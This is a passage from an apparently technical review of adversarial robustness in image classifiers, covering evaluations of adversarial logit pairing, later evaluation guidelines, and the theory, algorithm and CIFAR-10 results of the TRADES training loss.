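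The networks the group trained itself give a cleaner test of pairing, because each has a counterpart trained the same way without the pairing term. In the next table, "mixed" means the M-PGD label loss. Each cell gives accuracy without pairing, then with it. The group trained the Tiny ImageNet networks on adversarial images aimed at the least likely class.

| Dataset and label loss | Natural accuracy | Customary PGD | Strongest PGD |
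|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mixed | 99.1 → 98.3% | 95.6 → 97.2% | 88.2 → 89.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial only | 98.9 → 98.4% | 95.2 → 96.6% | 88.0 → 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 73.8 → 70.4% | 18.6 → 21.8% | 7.3 → 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial only | 65.7 → 65.7% | 16.0 → 19.0% | 6.7 → 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, mixed | 46.3 → 45.2% | 25.1 → 26.3% | 9.4 → 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial only | 41.2 → 37.0% | 25.5 → 25.4% | 16.3 → 16.5% |

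Pairing helped networks trained on a mix of clean and adversarial images on every dataset, by 1.7 to 4.1 points under the strongest attack. When the label loss used only adversarial images, pairing had no clear benefit. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by 1.4 and 3.0 points under the customary attack but lowered it under the stronger one. These gains probably came from changes to the loss surface that hindered the weaker attack. The results also suggest that pairing mostly makes up for the adversarial images that mixed training leaves out, though the study didn't test this.

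The surviving gains are small. The 0.2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet amounts to two of the 1,000 test images, and natural accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The 1.7-point gain on MNIST is not much larger than the sampling error on 1,000 images. The CIFAR-10 gain is probably real, and ALP with only clean images in the label loss did slightly better still, at 10.7% against 7.3% for mixed adversarial training. But a network that always gave the same class would keep about 10% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, so none of the networks had useful robustness at this budget. The researchers left open whether even the remaining gains reflected true robustness or only a loss surface that their best attack could not fully maximize.

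Later attacks did not remove ALP's benefit under ordinary image changes such as noise, blur and weather. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* tested a Tiny ImageNet network fine-tuned with ALP, apparently the one that fell to 3.6%. The network's predicted class changed 41% less often between successive frames of a gradually altered picture. This stability is useful, but it is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who searches for the worst case.

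### The two objections to the objective

Engstrom and colleagues criticised ALP for using targeted attacks in training and for including clean images in its loss. The min-max problem behind adversarial training fits the network only to perturbed images.

In the later study, training on clean images as well as adversarial ones did not by itself reduce robustness on the two smaller datasets. Without logit pairing, networks trained on both had 88.2% accuracy on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, compared with 88.0% and 6.7% for networks trained on adversarial images alone. On Tiny ImageNet with targeted training, adding clean images lowered accuracy under attack from 16.3% to 9.4%.

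Leaving adversarial images out of the label loss was much worse on Tiny ImageNet. A network that Mosbach and colleagues trained this way from scratch kept 0.8% accuracy under attack. The network that fell to 0.6% in the July attack used the same kind of loss, as did the released Tiny ImageNet network that fell to 3.6%. The two studies' results agree for this kind of network. The later study's conclusions were milder because it also covered smaller datasets and networks with adversarial images in the label loss, the version Kannan's group had mainly recommended.

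The evidence on targeted training is mixed. For networks trained on both clean and adversarial images, switching from targeted to untargeted attacks in training raised Tiny ImageNet accuracy under the strongest random-target attack from 9.4% to 17.9% without pairing and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. Mosbach and colleagues took this as confirming the objection to targeted training. But among their networks trained only on adversarial images, targeted training did better, with 16.3% accuracy against 12.5% for untargeted training. The untargeted network reached only 19.6% accuracy on clean images, so the stricter untargeted attack may have made training too hard at a budget of 16/255.

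### How evaluation changed afterwards

The two studies were among many that broke published defences, so they were not solely responsible for the change in practice that followed. The 2019 evaluation guidelines by Carlini and colleagues list both among more than a dozen papers that exposed faulty evaluations. Goodfellow and Kurakin, two of the three ALP authors, helped write the guidelines, as did Athalye, who had helped break ALP.

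Several of the guidelines' recommendations address faults in the ALP evaluation. They recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve flattens, which on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually takes 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1. They also recommend trying at least ten random starts and running both targeted and untargeted attacks. Finally, they recommend releasing the same network that was evaluated, since a different one makes any comparison with the paper unreliable. The guidelines don't mention ALP here, but its authors' reply is a clear example of this problem.

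When they designed AutoAttack, Croce and Hein cited Mosbach's study as evidence that the choice of PGD's fixed step size can greatly change the result. With cross-entropy as the attack loss, their APGD, which adjusts its own step size, beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 published models. The exceptions were mainly defences with masked gradients, where constant steps of twice the budget worked best. Unusually large steps had also caused much of the accuracy loss in the squeezed MNIST networks.

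Plotting the loss surface also became a routine check. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* began by plotting the loss around an image, as the 2018 studies had, and found it full of spikes. It then used a newer test, which replaces the network's last layer with one built so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The attack originally used to evaluate the defence found one in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to support any claim of robustness.

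That defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. An attack adapted to the defence's randomness and its method of combining layers reduced its accuracy to 11.3%. The evaluators also had to correct a bug in the first version of their attack, which had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. They now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate script.

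## TRADES in theory: natural error plus boundary error

Kannan and colleagues had no theorem linking the ALP penalty to the share of images whose predicted label an attacker can change. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, set out to derive a pairing loss from such a theorem. They split robust error into natural error and boundary error, found a differentiable upper bound for each, and trained on the sum. They called the resulting loss TRADES, for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". The theorems cover only two-class problems, and the loss people train with departs from them in several ways.

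### Splitting robust error

Suppose the label $y$ is either +1 or −1 and the network outputs a single score $f(x)$. A positive score means it predicts +1 and a negative score means it predicts −1, so the prediction is right when $f(x)y>0$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. There are three error rates:

- Natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}(f)$, is the probability that $f(X)Y\le 0$.
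- Robust error, $R_{\text{rob}}(f)$, is the probability that some $X'$ within $\epsilon$ of $X$ has $f(X')Y\le 0$.
- Boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$, is the probability that $f(X)Y>0$ but some $X'$ within $\epsilon$ of $X$ has $f(X)f(X')\le 0$. These inputs get the right answer, but the attacker can push them across the boundary.

The paper states without proof that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

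The proof has two cases. If the network misclassifies $X$, the attacker can choose $X'=X$, so every natural error is also a robust error. If the network classifies $X$ correctly, then $f(X)$ has the same sign as $Y$, so $f(X')Y\le 0$ holds exactly when $f(X)f(X')\le 0$, which is the condition for a boundary error. The two cases never overlap, so the robust error is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error.

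The same split works for any number of classes. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%. Most of its errors under attack are on images it classifies correctly without the attack.

### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem to show that natural error and boundary error can conflict. The input is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. They cut this interval into stripes as wide as the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ and alternate the true label from stripe to stripe. With $\epsilon=0.1$ there are ten stripes, so inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

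The Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class at every input, makes no natural errors here. But every input lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always change the answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer.

| | Bayes classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
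| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2. Each negative input $x$ can be paired with the positive input $x+0.1$. The attacker can move both to the same point, where the classifier assigns a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of them.

The example is artificial because perturbations within the budget can change an input's true class, and small budgets are usually justified by the assumption that they don't. If an attacker moves an input from 0.05 to 0.12, it lands in a positive stripe, and the Bayes classifier correctly calls it positive. Robust error counts this as a mistake because it compares the answer with the label of the original input. If the budget shrinks to 0.025 while the stripes stay the same, the attacker can flip only inputs within that distance of one of the nine internal edges, and the Bayes classifier's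 robust error falls to 0.45, below that of the constant classifier.

### Calibrated losses and the ψ-transform

To train on this decomposition, Zhang and colleagues needed differentiable substitutes for both error rates. For natural error, they used the theory of classification-calibrated losses. A surrogate loss $\phi$ is a function of the product $f(x)y$ that is larger when the product is negative. Examples are the hinge loss, $\max(1-f(x)y,\,0)$, and the logistic loss, $\log_2(1+e^{-f(x)y})$.

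Suppose the label at some input is positive with probability 0.8. Predicting "positive" is wrong 20% of the time and predicting "negative" is wrong 80% of the time, so the wrong choice adds 60 percentage points of error. With the hinge loss, the best score is 1, with an expected loss of $0.8\cdot 0+0.2\cdot 2=0.4$. Among scores that are zero or negative, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1, so the wrong choice raises the hinge loss by at least 0.6. For the logistic loss, the two minima are 0.722 and 1, a gap of 0.278.

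A loss is calibrated if this gap is positive whenever one class is more likely than the other. The ψ-transform expresses the gap as a function of the extra error $\theta$, which is 0.6 in the example. (Formally, $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the gap.) For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, and for the logistic loss $\psi(0.6)=0.278$. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that

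$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\big)\le R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi,$$

where $R_\phi$ is the expected surrogate loss and a star marks the lowest value that any function can reach. Lowering the surrogate loss to its minimum therefore brings natural error down to its minimum too, at a rate that depends on the loss. If the surrogate loss is 0.01 above its minimum, natural error is at most 1 point above its own minimum with the hinge loss, but may be nearly 12 points above it with the logistic loss.

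### The upper bound and why it needs no label

The main result is Theorem 3.1 in the paper. It holds for any score function, any data distribution and any $\lambda>0$, provided that $\phi$ is calibrated, never negative and at least 1 at zero:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big).$$

The proof goes as follows:

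1. Subtract $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ from both sides of the decomposition. The left side becomes the excess natural error plus the boundary error.
2. Bound the excess natural error with the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues.
3. Bound the boundary error by the probability that $X$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.
4. Rewrite "within $\epsilon$ of the boundary" as "some allowed $X'$ makes $f(X)f(X')/\lambda$ zero or negative". Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ doesn't change the sign.
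5. Replace the resulting count of 0 or 1 with $\phi$, which is never smaller. It is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative, and never below 0 otherwise.

(The last step needs $\phi$ to be at least 1 for every negative argument, a condition the theorem doesn't list but all the losses in the paper meet.)

Step 3 drops the label. An input is close to the boundary if the network's answer changes nearby, and checking this requires only the scores at $X$ and $X'$. Zhang and colleagues point out that the boundary term can therefore use unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. Dropping the label loosens the bound by at most the natural error, because the term now also counts misclassified inputs near the boundary. For those inputs, training has the unwelcome effect of pushing the boundary away, which makes the wrong answer more stable.

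Standard adversarial training also minimises an upper bound on robust error, the worst-case loss $\max\phi(f(X')Y)$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound may not be tight and may not capture the trade-off, but their bound is not always tighter. For example, if a positive input has a score of 0.5 and the attacker can lower it only to 0.4, no attack succeeds. With the hinge loss, the standard bound for this input is 0.6. Their bound, the sum of the natural loss and the boundary term, is 1.3 with $\lambda=1$ and 0.5 with $\lambda=0.1$.

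### What the lower bound does not show

Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound. If the loss falls to zero as its argument grows, then for any target value of the excess error $R_{\text{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\text{nat}}$, some distribution, score function and $\lambda$ make the upper bound tight to within an arbitrarily small amount. So no tighter bound of this form can hold for all distributions and measurable predictors, as Zhang and colleagues note.

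This is a worst-case result. The proof uses a classifier that answers "negative" at every input, while "positive" is at least as likely everywhere. Its boundary error is zero, so its robust error equals its natural error. The proof then makes $\lambda$ small enough for the boundary term to vanish, which leaves only the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues. For example, suppose every input is positive with probability 0.8, the classifier scores every input −0.01, and $\lambda=0.0001$. With the hinge loss, the true excess error is 0.6 and the bound is 0.606. The proof does not establish how tight the boundary term is for a classifier that has a boundary, or for any distribution resembling photographs.

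Zhang and colleagues also tested how tight the bound is. They trained a small network with the hinge loss to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, and computed both sides of the bound for four values of $\lambda$. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they call very small. However, the robust error was also only 0.006 to 0.007, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounded. Nearly all of the right-hand side came from the boundary term. The task was also one of the easiest in image classification, and they estimated its best natural error as zero.

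### From the theorem to the training loss

The theorems led Zhang and colleagues to this objective:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}.$$

The TRADES objective omits the $\psi^{-1}$ that appears in the bound. According to a footnote, the paper drops it for simplicity and relies on $\lambda$ to approximate its effect. The omission changes nothing for the hinge loss, where $\psi^{-1}(u)=u$. For the logistic loss, the slope of $\psi^{-1}$ is nearly 6 when the excess loss is 0.01 and under 2 when it is 0.1. The bound therefore puts more weight on the natural loss as training reduces it, which a constant $\lambda$ cannot reproduce.

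The theorem holds for every $\lambda$, so it doesn't determine which one to use. The choice matters a great deal, as the striped example shows. With the hinge loss, the Bayes classifier with scores of ±1 has a natural loss of 0 and a boundary term of $1+1/\lambda$, while the constant classifier with a score of 1 has a natural loss of 1 and a boundary term of $\max(1-1/\lambda,\,0)$.

| | Bayes classifier | Constant classifier |
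|---|---|---|
| Objective with λ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Objective with λ = 10 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

At $\lambda=10$, the Bayes classifier has the lowest objective value, even though its robust error is twice that of the constant classifier. This agrees with the paper's remark that the solution tends to the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ grows and to the constant classifier as $\lambda$ shrinks. Zhang and colleagues swept $1/\lambda$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then used values of 1 or 6.

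The largest gap between the theory and the training loss is the step from two classes to many. With ten logits there is no single product $f(X)f(X')$, so TRADES replaces $\phi$ with a multi-class loss between the two outputs and uses $1/\lambda$ to multiply the boundary term instead of rescaling the scores. The paper calls this a heuristic. The KL divergence, the usual choice for this term, isn't an upper bound on the boundary error, whatever fixed weight it is given. If the probabilities change from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), the predicted class flips but the divergence is only 0.0003.

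As in standard adversarial training, PGD may miss the true maximum over $X'$. The theorem also concerns the whole data distribution, whereas training uses a finite sample, and Zhang and colleagues left the finite-sample analysis to future work. These limitations don't mean the loss works badly, but as with any other pairing loss, only experiments can show how well it performs.

### Do surrogate losses lead to the lowest robust error?

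The left side of the bound is the robust error minus the best natural error, $R^*_{\text{nat}}$. In the striped example, the best natural error is 0 and the best robust error is 1/2, so the left side can never fall below 1/2. Consistency would be a more useful guarantee. It requires robust error to approach its minimum whenever a sequence of score functions brings the surrogate loss to its minimum.

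In ordinary classification, calibrated losses such as the hinge and logistic losses are consistent over all measurable functions. Under attack, the loss at an input also depends on the scores at neighbouring inputs, and calibration no longer guarantees consistency. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, began the study of calibration for robust error with linear models and left a full characterisation of consistency open. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, then proved that some earlier calibration results do not guarantee consistency, and concluded that many commonly used losses have no guarantee. They also proved consistency for several families of losses under realizability assumptions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) states that calibration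 is still necessary but not sufficient in this setting.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, noted that papers on the question contradicted each other, and pointed to differences in how those papers counted a score of exactly zero. They also proved that no convex loss, including the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, is calibrated or consistent for robust error.

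In the stripes example, a classifier can keep the Bayes classifier's predictions but shrink its scores to +0.01 and −0.01. The attacker can flip the prediction on every input, so the worst-case hinge loss is 1.01 everywhere. No score function can have an average worst-case loss below 1, because the attacker can move a negative input and its positive partner to the same point, where any score $s$ gives the pair a total loss of at least $(1-s)+(1+s)=2$. The shrunken classifier is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible loss, and shrinking the scores further narrows the gap, but its robust error stays at 1, twice the minimum.

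Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. A worst-case loss is consistent for every distribution if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha\;\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)<\phi(0).$$

When the two classes are equally likely, some decisive score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. Convex losses can't meet this condition, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. The ρ-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$, does meet it, because its average is 1/2 at a score of $\rho$ and 1 at a score of zero. With this loss, the robust error exceeds its best possible value by at most as much as the worst-case surrogate loss exceeds its own. The TRADES bound gives no guarantee of this kind. However, the ρ-margin loss is flat for negative scores, so inputs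 already on the wrong side of the decision boundary contribute no gradient.

Convex losses are still consistent for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), by Natalie Frank, shows that if the inputs have a probability density, convex losses are consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique, which means that any classifier lying between two optimal ones is also optimal. The stripes violate this condition. "Always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, with a robust error of 1/2, but the Bayes classifier lies between them, since it is positive on only some of the stripes, and has a robust error of 1. For two bell curves of equal width, the condition holds as long as the budget is less than half the distance between their means.

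*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) added rates of convergence, including one for convex losses under the uniqueness condition. The guarantee for the two bell curves weakens as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, and fails at that point. A much simpler bound holds if some classifier has zero robust error, which is the case whenever the two classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Any classifier's robust error is then at most its worst-case surrogate loss divided by $\phi(0)$, even for convex losses.

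These negative results do not affect Theorem 3.1, which needs calibration only for the loss on clean inputs, where the classical theory applies. They concern losses that take the worst value of a single function over the budget, whereas the TRADES loss has two terms. The TRADES loss also avoids the problem in the striped example. With $\lambda=1$, the shrunken Bayes classifier has a loss of 1.99 and the constant classifier with a score of 1 has a loss of only 1, because the boundary term penalizes small scores. But the ranking at $\lambda=10$ shows that the TRADES loss can still favour the less robust of two classifiers.

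Consistency would not guarantee low error for real networks either. It applies only as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all functions, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that before then, a lower surrogate loss need not mean a lower error. Neural networks of a fixed size form a restricted family of classifiers, and the same paper cites a result that minimising a convex surrogate over a restricted family can give an error close to one even when another member has an error close to zero.

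### Is the trade-off inherent?

The striped example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, which *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) had already proved with a different construction. One feature agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time, and many others each correlate with it very weakly. Together, the weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but an attacker with a small budget can reverse all of them at once. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy then has at most 19% robust accuracy, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

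Photographs may not behave like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets and found that they were more than twice the usual perturbation budgets. They showed that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on data separated like this, which fits the condition for zero robust error in Frank's bounds. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that generalise poorly or don't make the network smooth enough around the data. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, was a co-author.

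*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a trade-off can arise even when a perfect classifier exists. In noiseless linear regression, adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to a small training set can raise the error on ordinary inputs. The true model fits all the data, but the sample is too small to identify it. The paper's remedy is to label extra unlabelled data with a conventionally trained model, then train robustly on all the data. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, this improved both natural and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone.

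For images at the usual budgets, the second pair of papers seems closer to the truth. The impossibility examples depend on an attacker who can erase the evidence for the true class, but people easily recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255. The evidence is not conclusive, because distances between the images in a dataset don't prove that the whole distribution is separated. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn it from 50,000 images.

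## TRADES in practice: the KL loss and its algorithm

The TRADES theorems cover two classes, but the loss in everyday use handles any number. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $p(x)$ be the network's softmax probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first term trains the model to predict the label from the clean image. The second is a pairing term, equal to the largest divergence between the model's clean and perturbed predictions that an attacker can cause within the budget. Its weight is $\beta$ (the paper's $1/\lambda$). The label appears only in the first term, so training never compares the model's prediction on a perturbed image with the label.

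Suppose the perturbed copy in the worked example is the worst one within the perturbation budget. With $\beta=6$ the loss is $0.357+6\times0.208\approx1.608$, of which 78% comes from the KL term. With $\beta=1$ the loss is 0.565, and the KL term's share falls to 37%.

The weight determines which of two networks has the lower loss. A second, less confident network assigns probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to the clean image and (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) to the perturbed one. It classifies both correctly, whereas the first network gets the perturbed image wrong. The second network's cross-entropy is 0.693 and its divergence is only 0.006.

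| | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident network, fooled by the attack | 0.565 | 1.608 |
| Cautious network, not fooled | 0.700 | 0.732 |

At $\beta=1$ training favours the network that the attacker can fool, and at $\beta=6$ it favours the other.

### Cross-entropy on paper, KL in the code

Zhang and colleagues wrote the pairing term with a general multi-class loss and named cross-entropy as their choice. Cross-entropy between two distributions equals the entropy of the first plus the KL divergence between them. In the worked example, the cross-entropy is $0.802+0.208=1.010$, which would bring the full loss at $\beta=6$ to 6.418.

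The two versions are equivalent for the attack, because the entropy of the clean prediction doesn't depend on $x'$. The weight updates differ, because the entropy term rewards confident clean predictions whether or not they are correct. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, point out that the attack in the released code maximises the KL divergence. They omit the entropy term from their analysis because they consider it redundant with the label loss, which is roughly true when the network already classifies correctly.

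### The algorithm, line by line

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set the budget to 0.031, slightly less than 8/255. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel.
3. Compute the gradient of the pairing term with respect to the pixels of the copy, holding the clean image and the weights fixed.
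4. Move each pixel by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project the copy back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the copy has taken $K=10$ steps.
6. Update the weights once, using the gradient of the clean cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the pairing term, averaged over the batch.

A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of the budget on the fifth step, so the remaining steps affect only pixels that change direction. The ten attack steps account for most of the computation, and Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

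Without step 2, PGD would start at the clean image and stay there for all ten steps. At that point the two outputs are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. PGD moves by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. An attack on the label loss avoids this problem because the gradient of that loss at the clean image is zero only if the network already assigns probability 1 to the correct label.

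The same thing follows from an expansion around the clean image. For a small perturbation $\delta$, Helland and VanHoudnos write

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the probabilities change as the pixels move. The gradient is then $F\delta$. It vanishes at $\delta=0$ and is tiny after noise of 0.001, but PGD uses only its sign, so the first step is as long as any other. The expansion also implies that the penalty grows roughly with the square of the budget. A value of $\beta$ chosen at 8/255 therefore smooths the network much less at 4/255.

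### Which way round, and what the gradients do

The paper allows either order of the arguments in the KL term, and the usual order puts the clean probabilities first. The order can be misread in code because PyTorch's KL function takes the logarithm of the second distribution as its first argument. For example, the TRADES-style attack in the Torchattacks library passes the perturbed output first and the clean output second, which computes KL(clean ‖ perturbed). It also treats the clean output as a constant, which is correct because the attack changes only the perturbed copy.

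In the weight update, both outputs depend on the weights, and gradient flows through both. Write $p$ for the clean probabilities and $q$ for the perturbed ones. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is

- $q_k-p_k$ for the perturbed logit of class $k$,
- $p_k\big(\ln\tfrac{p_k}{q_k}-\mathrm{KL}\big)$ for the clean logit of class $k$.

In the worked example, the KL gradient for the perturbed image's logits is (−0.30, 0.30, 0). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the perturbed image's correct logit and lowers its rival. The KL gradient for the clean image's logits is (0.246, −0.225, −0.021), which lowers the correct logit. The label loss has a gradient of (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10), which raises it. At $\beta=1$ the two clean-image gradients nearly cancel for the correct class, leaving −0.054. At $\beta=6$ their sum is 1.175, so the update lowers the clean image's correct logit.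 The two images share the network's weights, so the actual changes in the outputs will differ from these figures, but the calculation shows how a large $\beta$ can reduce natural accuracy even on images the network classifies correctly.

Reversing the order of the two distributions makes little difference in this example but a large one when the network is confidently wrong, say with perturbed probabilities of (0.001, 0.998, 0.001). The largest gradient on a perturbed logit is then 0.80 in the usual order and 0.014 in the reversed order. In the reversed order, nearly all the correction is applied to the clean output, which moves toward the wrong class, and this is a good reason to keep the clean distribution first.

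### Sweeping β

Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with different values of $\beta$. They attacked each trained network with PGD-20, using a step size of 0.003. The last column is the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is a lower bound on the boundary error.

| β | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Gap |
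|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08 |

The trade-off worsens as the regularization weight 1/λ grows. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers natural accuracy by 5.3. The last step, from 4 to 5, adds only 0.39 points of robust accuracy and lowers natural accuracy by 1.18, and even that gain is doubtful because the paper gives a spread of ±0.33 for the final figure. On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1, there was hardly any trade-off, probably because the task is so easy. Robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% over the same range, while natural accuracy fell by a quarter of a point.

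Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to $\beta$ and recommend values from 1 to 10. This is fair in the sense that the method works throughout that range, but the choice still changes natural accuracy by several points. Far outside the range, the method does fail. Helland and VanHoudnos trained a similar network with $\beta=10{,}000$, and it labelled every CIFAR-10 image a ship. This is the constant classifier from the theory, whose predictions are perfectly stable but useless because they ignore the input.

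How much TRADES reduces natural accuracy also depends on the data. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with TRADES on five sets of small medical images, using $\beta=5$ and a budget of 4/255. Natural accuracy was about 2 to 12 points lower than with ordinary training. The drop was largest on pathology slides, where balanced accuracy (the average over classes) fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. On artificially corrupted versions of the same slides, the TRADES network scored higher, with 45.78% against 24.89% for the ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, the five TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, and the ordinary ones kept almost none.

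### The main CIFAR-10 result

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues used WRN-34-10, a much wider network of the type Mądry and colleagues had used. All figures below come from PGD-20 with a step size of 0.003.

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Label loss on clean and adversarial images, no pairing | 85.25% | 45.89% |
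| Pairing with random noise instead of an attack | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With $\beta=1$, TRADES beat standard adversarial training by 1.3 points in natural accuracy and 2.1 points in accuracy under attack. With $\beta=6$, it lost 2.4 points of natural accuracy but gained 9.6 points under attack, and boundary error fell from at least 40.3% to at least 28.3%. The group also trained its own network with standard adversarial training for use in other tests. That network reached 85.49% natural accuracy and 47.66% under attack. TRADES at $\beta=6$ lost almost no natural accuracy compared with this baseline.

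The noise row is for stability training, an older method that penalises the difference between a network's outputs on an image and on a copy with random noise. The resulting network was accurate but had no robustness, which suggests that a pairing term improves robustness only if the copy comes from an actual attack.

These numbers compare whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) compares the TRADES code with the 2020 implementation of standard adversarial training by Rice, Wong and Kolter. The TRADES code uses a smaller weight decay (the penalty that keeps weights small), starts its attack from Gaussian noise instead of a uniformly random point, and crafts adversarial images with batch normalisation in evaluation mode. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals, using stored averages in evaluation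 mode and the current batch's averages in training mode. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, switching between the two sets of choices could change robust accuracy by 5%, about half the headline gain. Measuring how much of that gain comes from the loss requires tests that hold everything else equal.

### How strong were the attacks?

Twenty steps of 0.003 add up to almost twice the budget of 0.031, so PGD could reach the edge. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% accuracy for their network under their own PGD-20, which took larger steps, so the version used here was probably a little weaker. Zhang and colleagues then ran 1,000 steps, a much better check than the ALP paper's ten, and accuracy at $\beta=6$ fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%.

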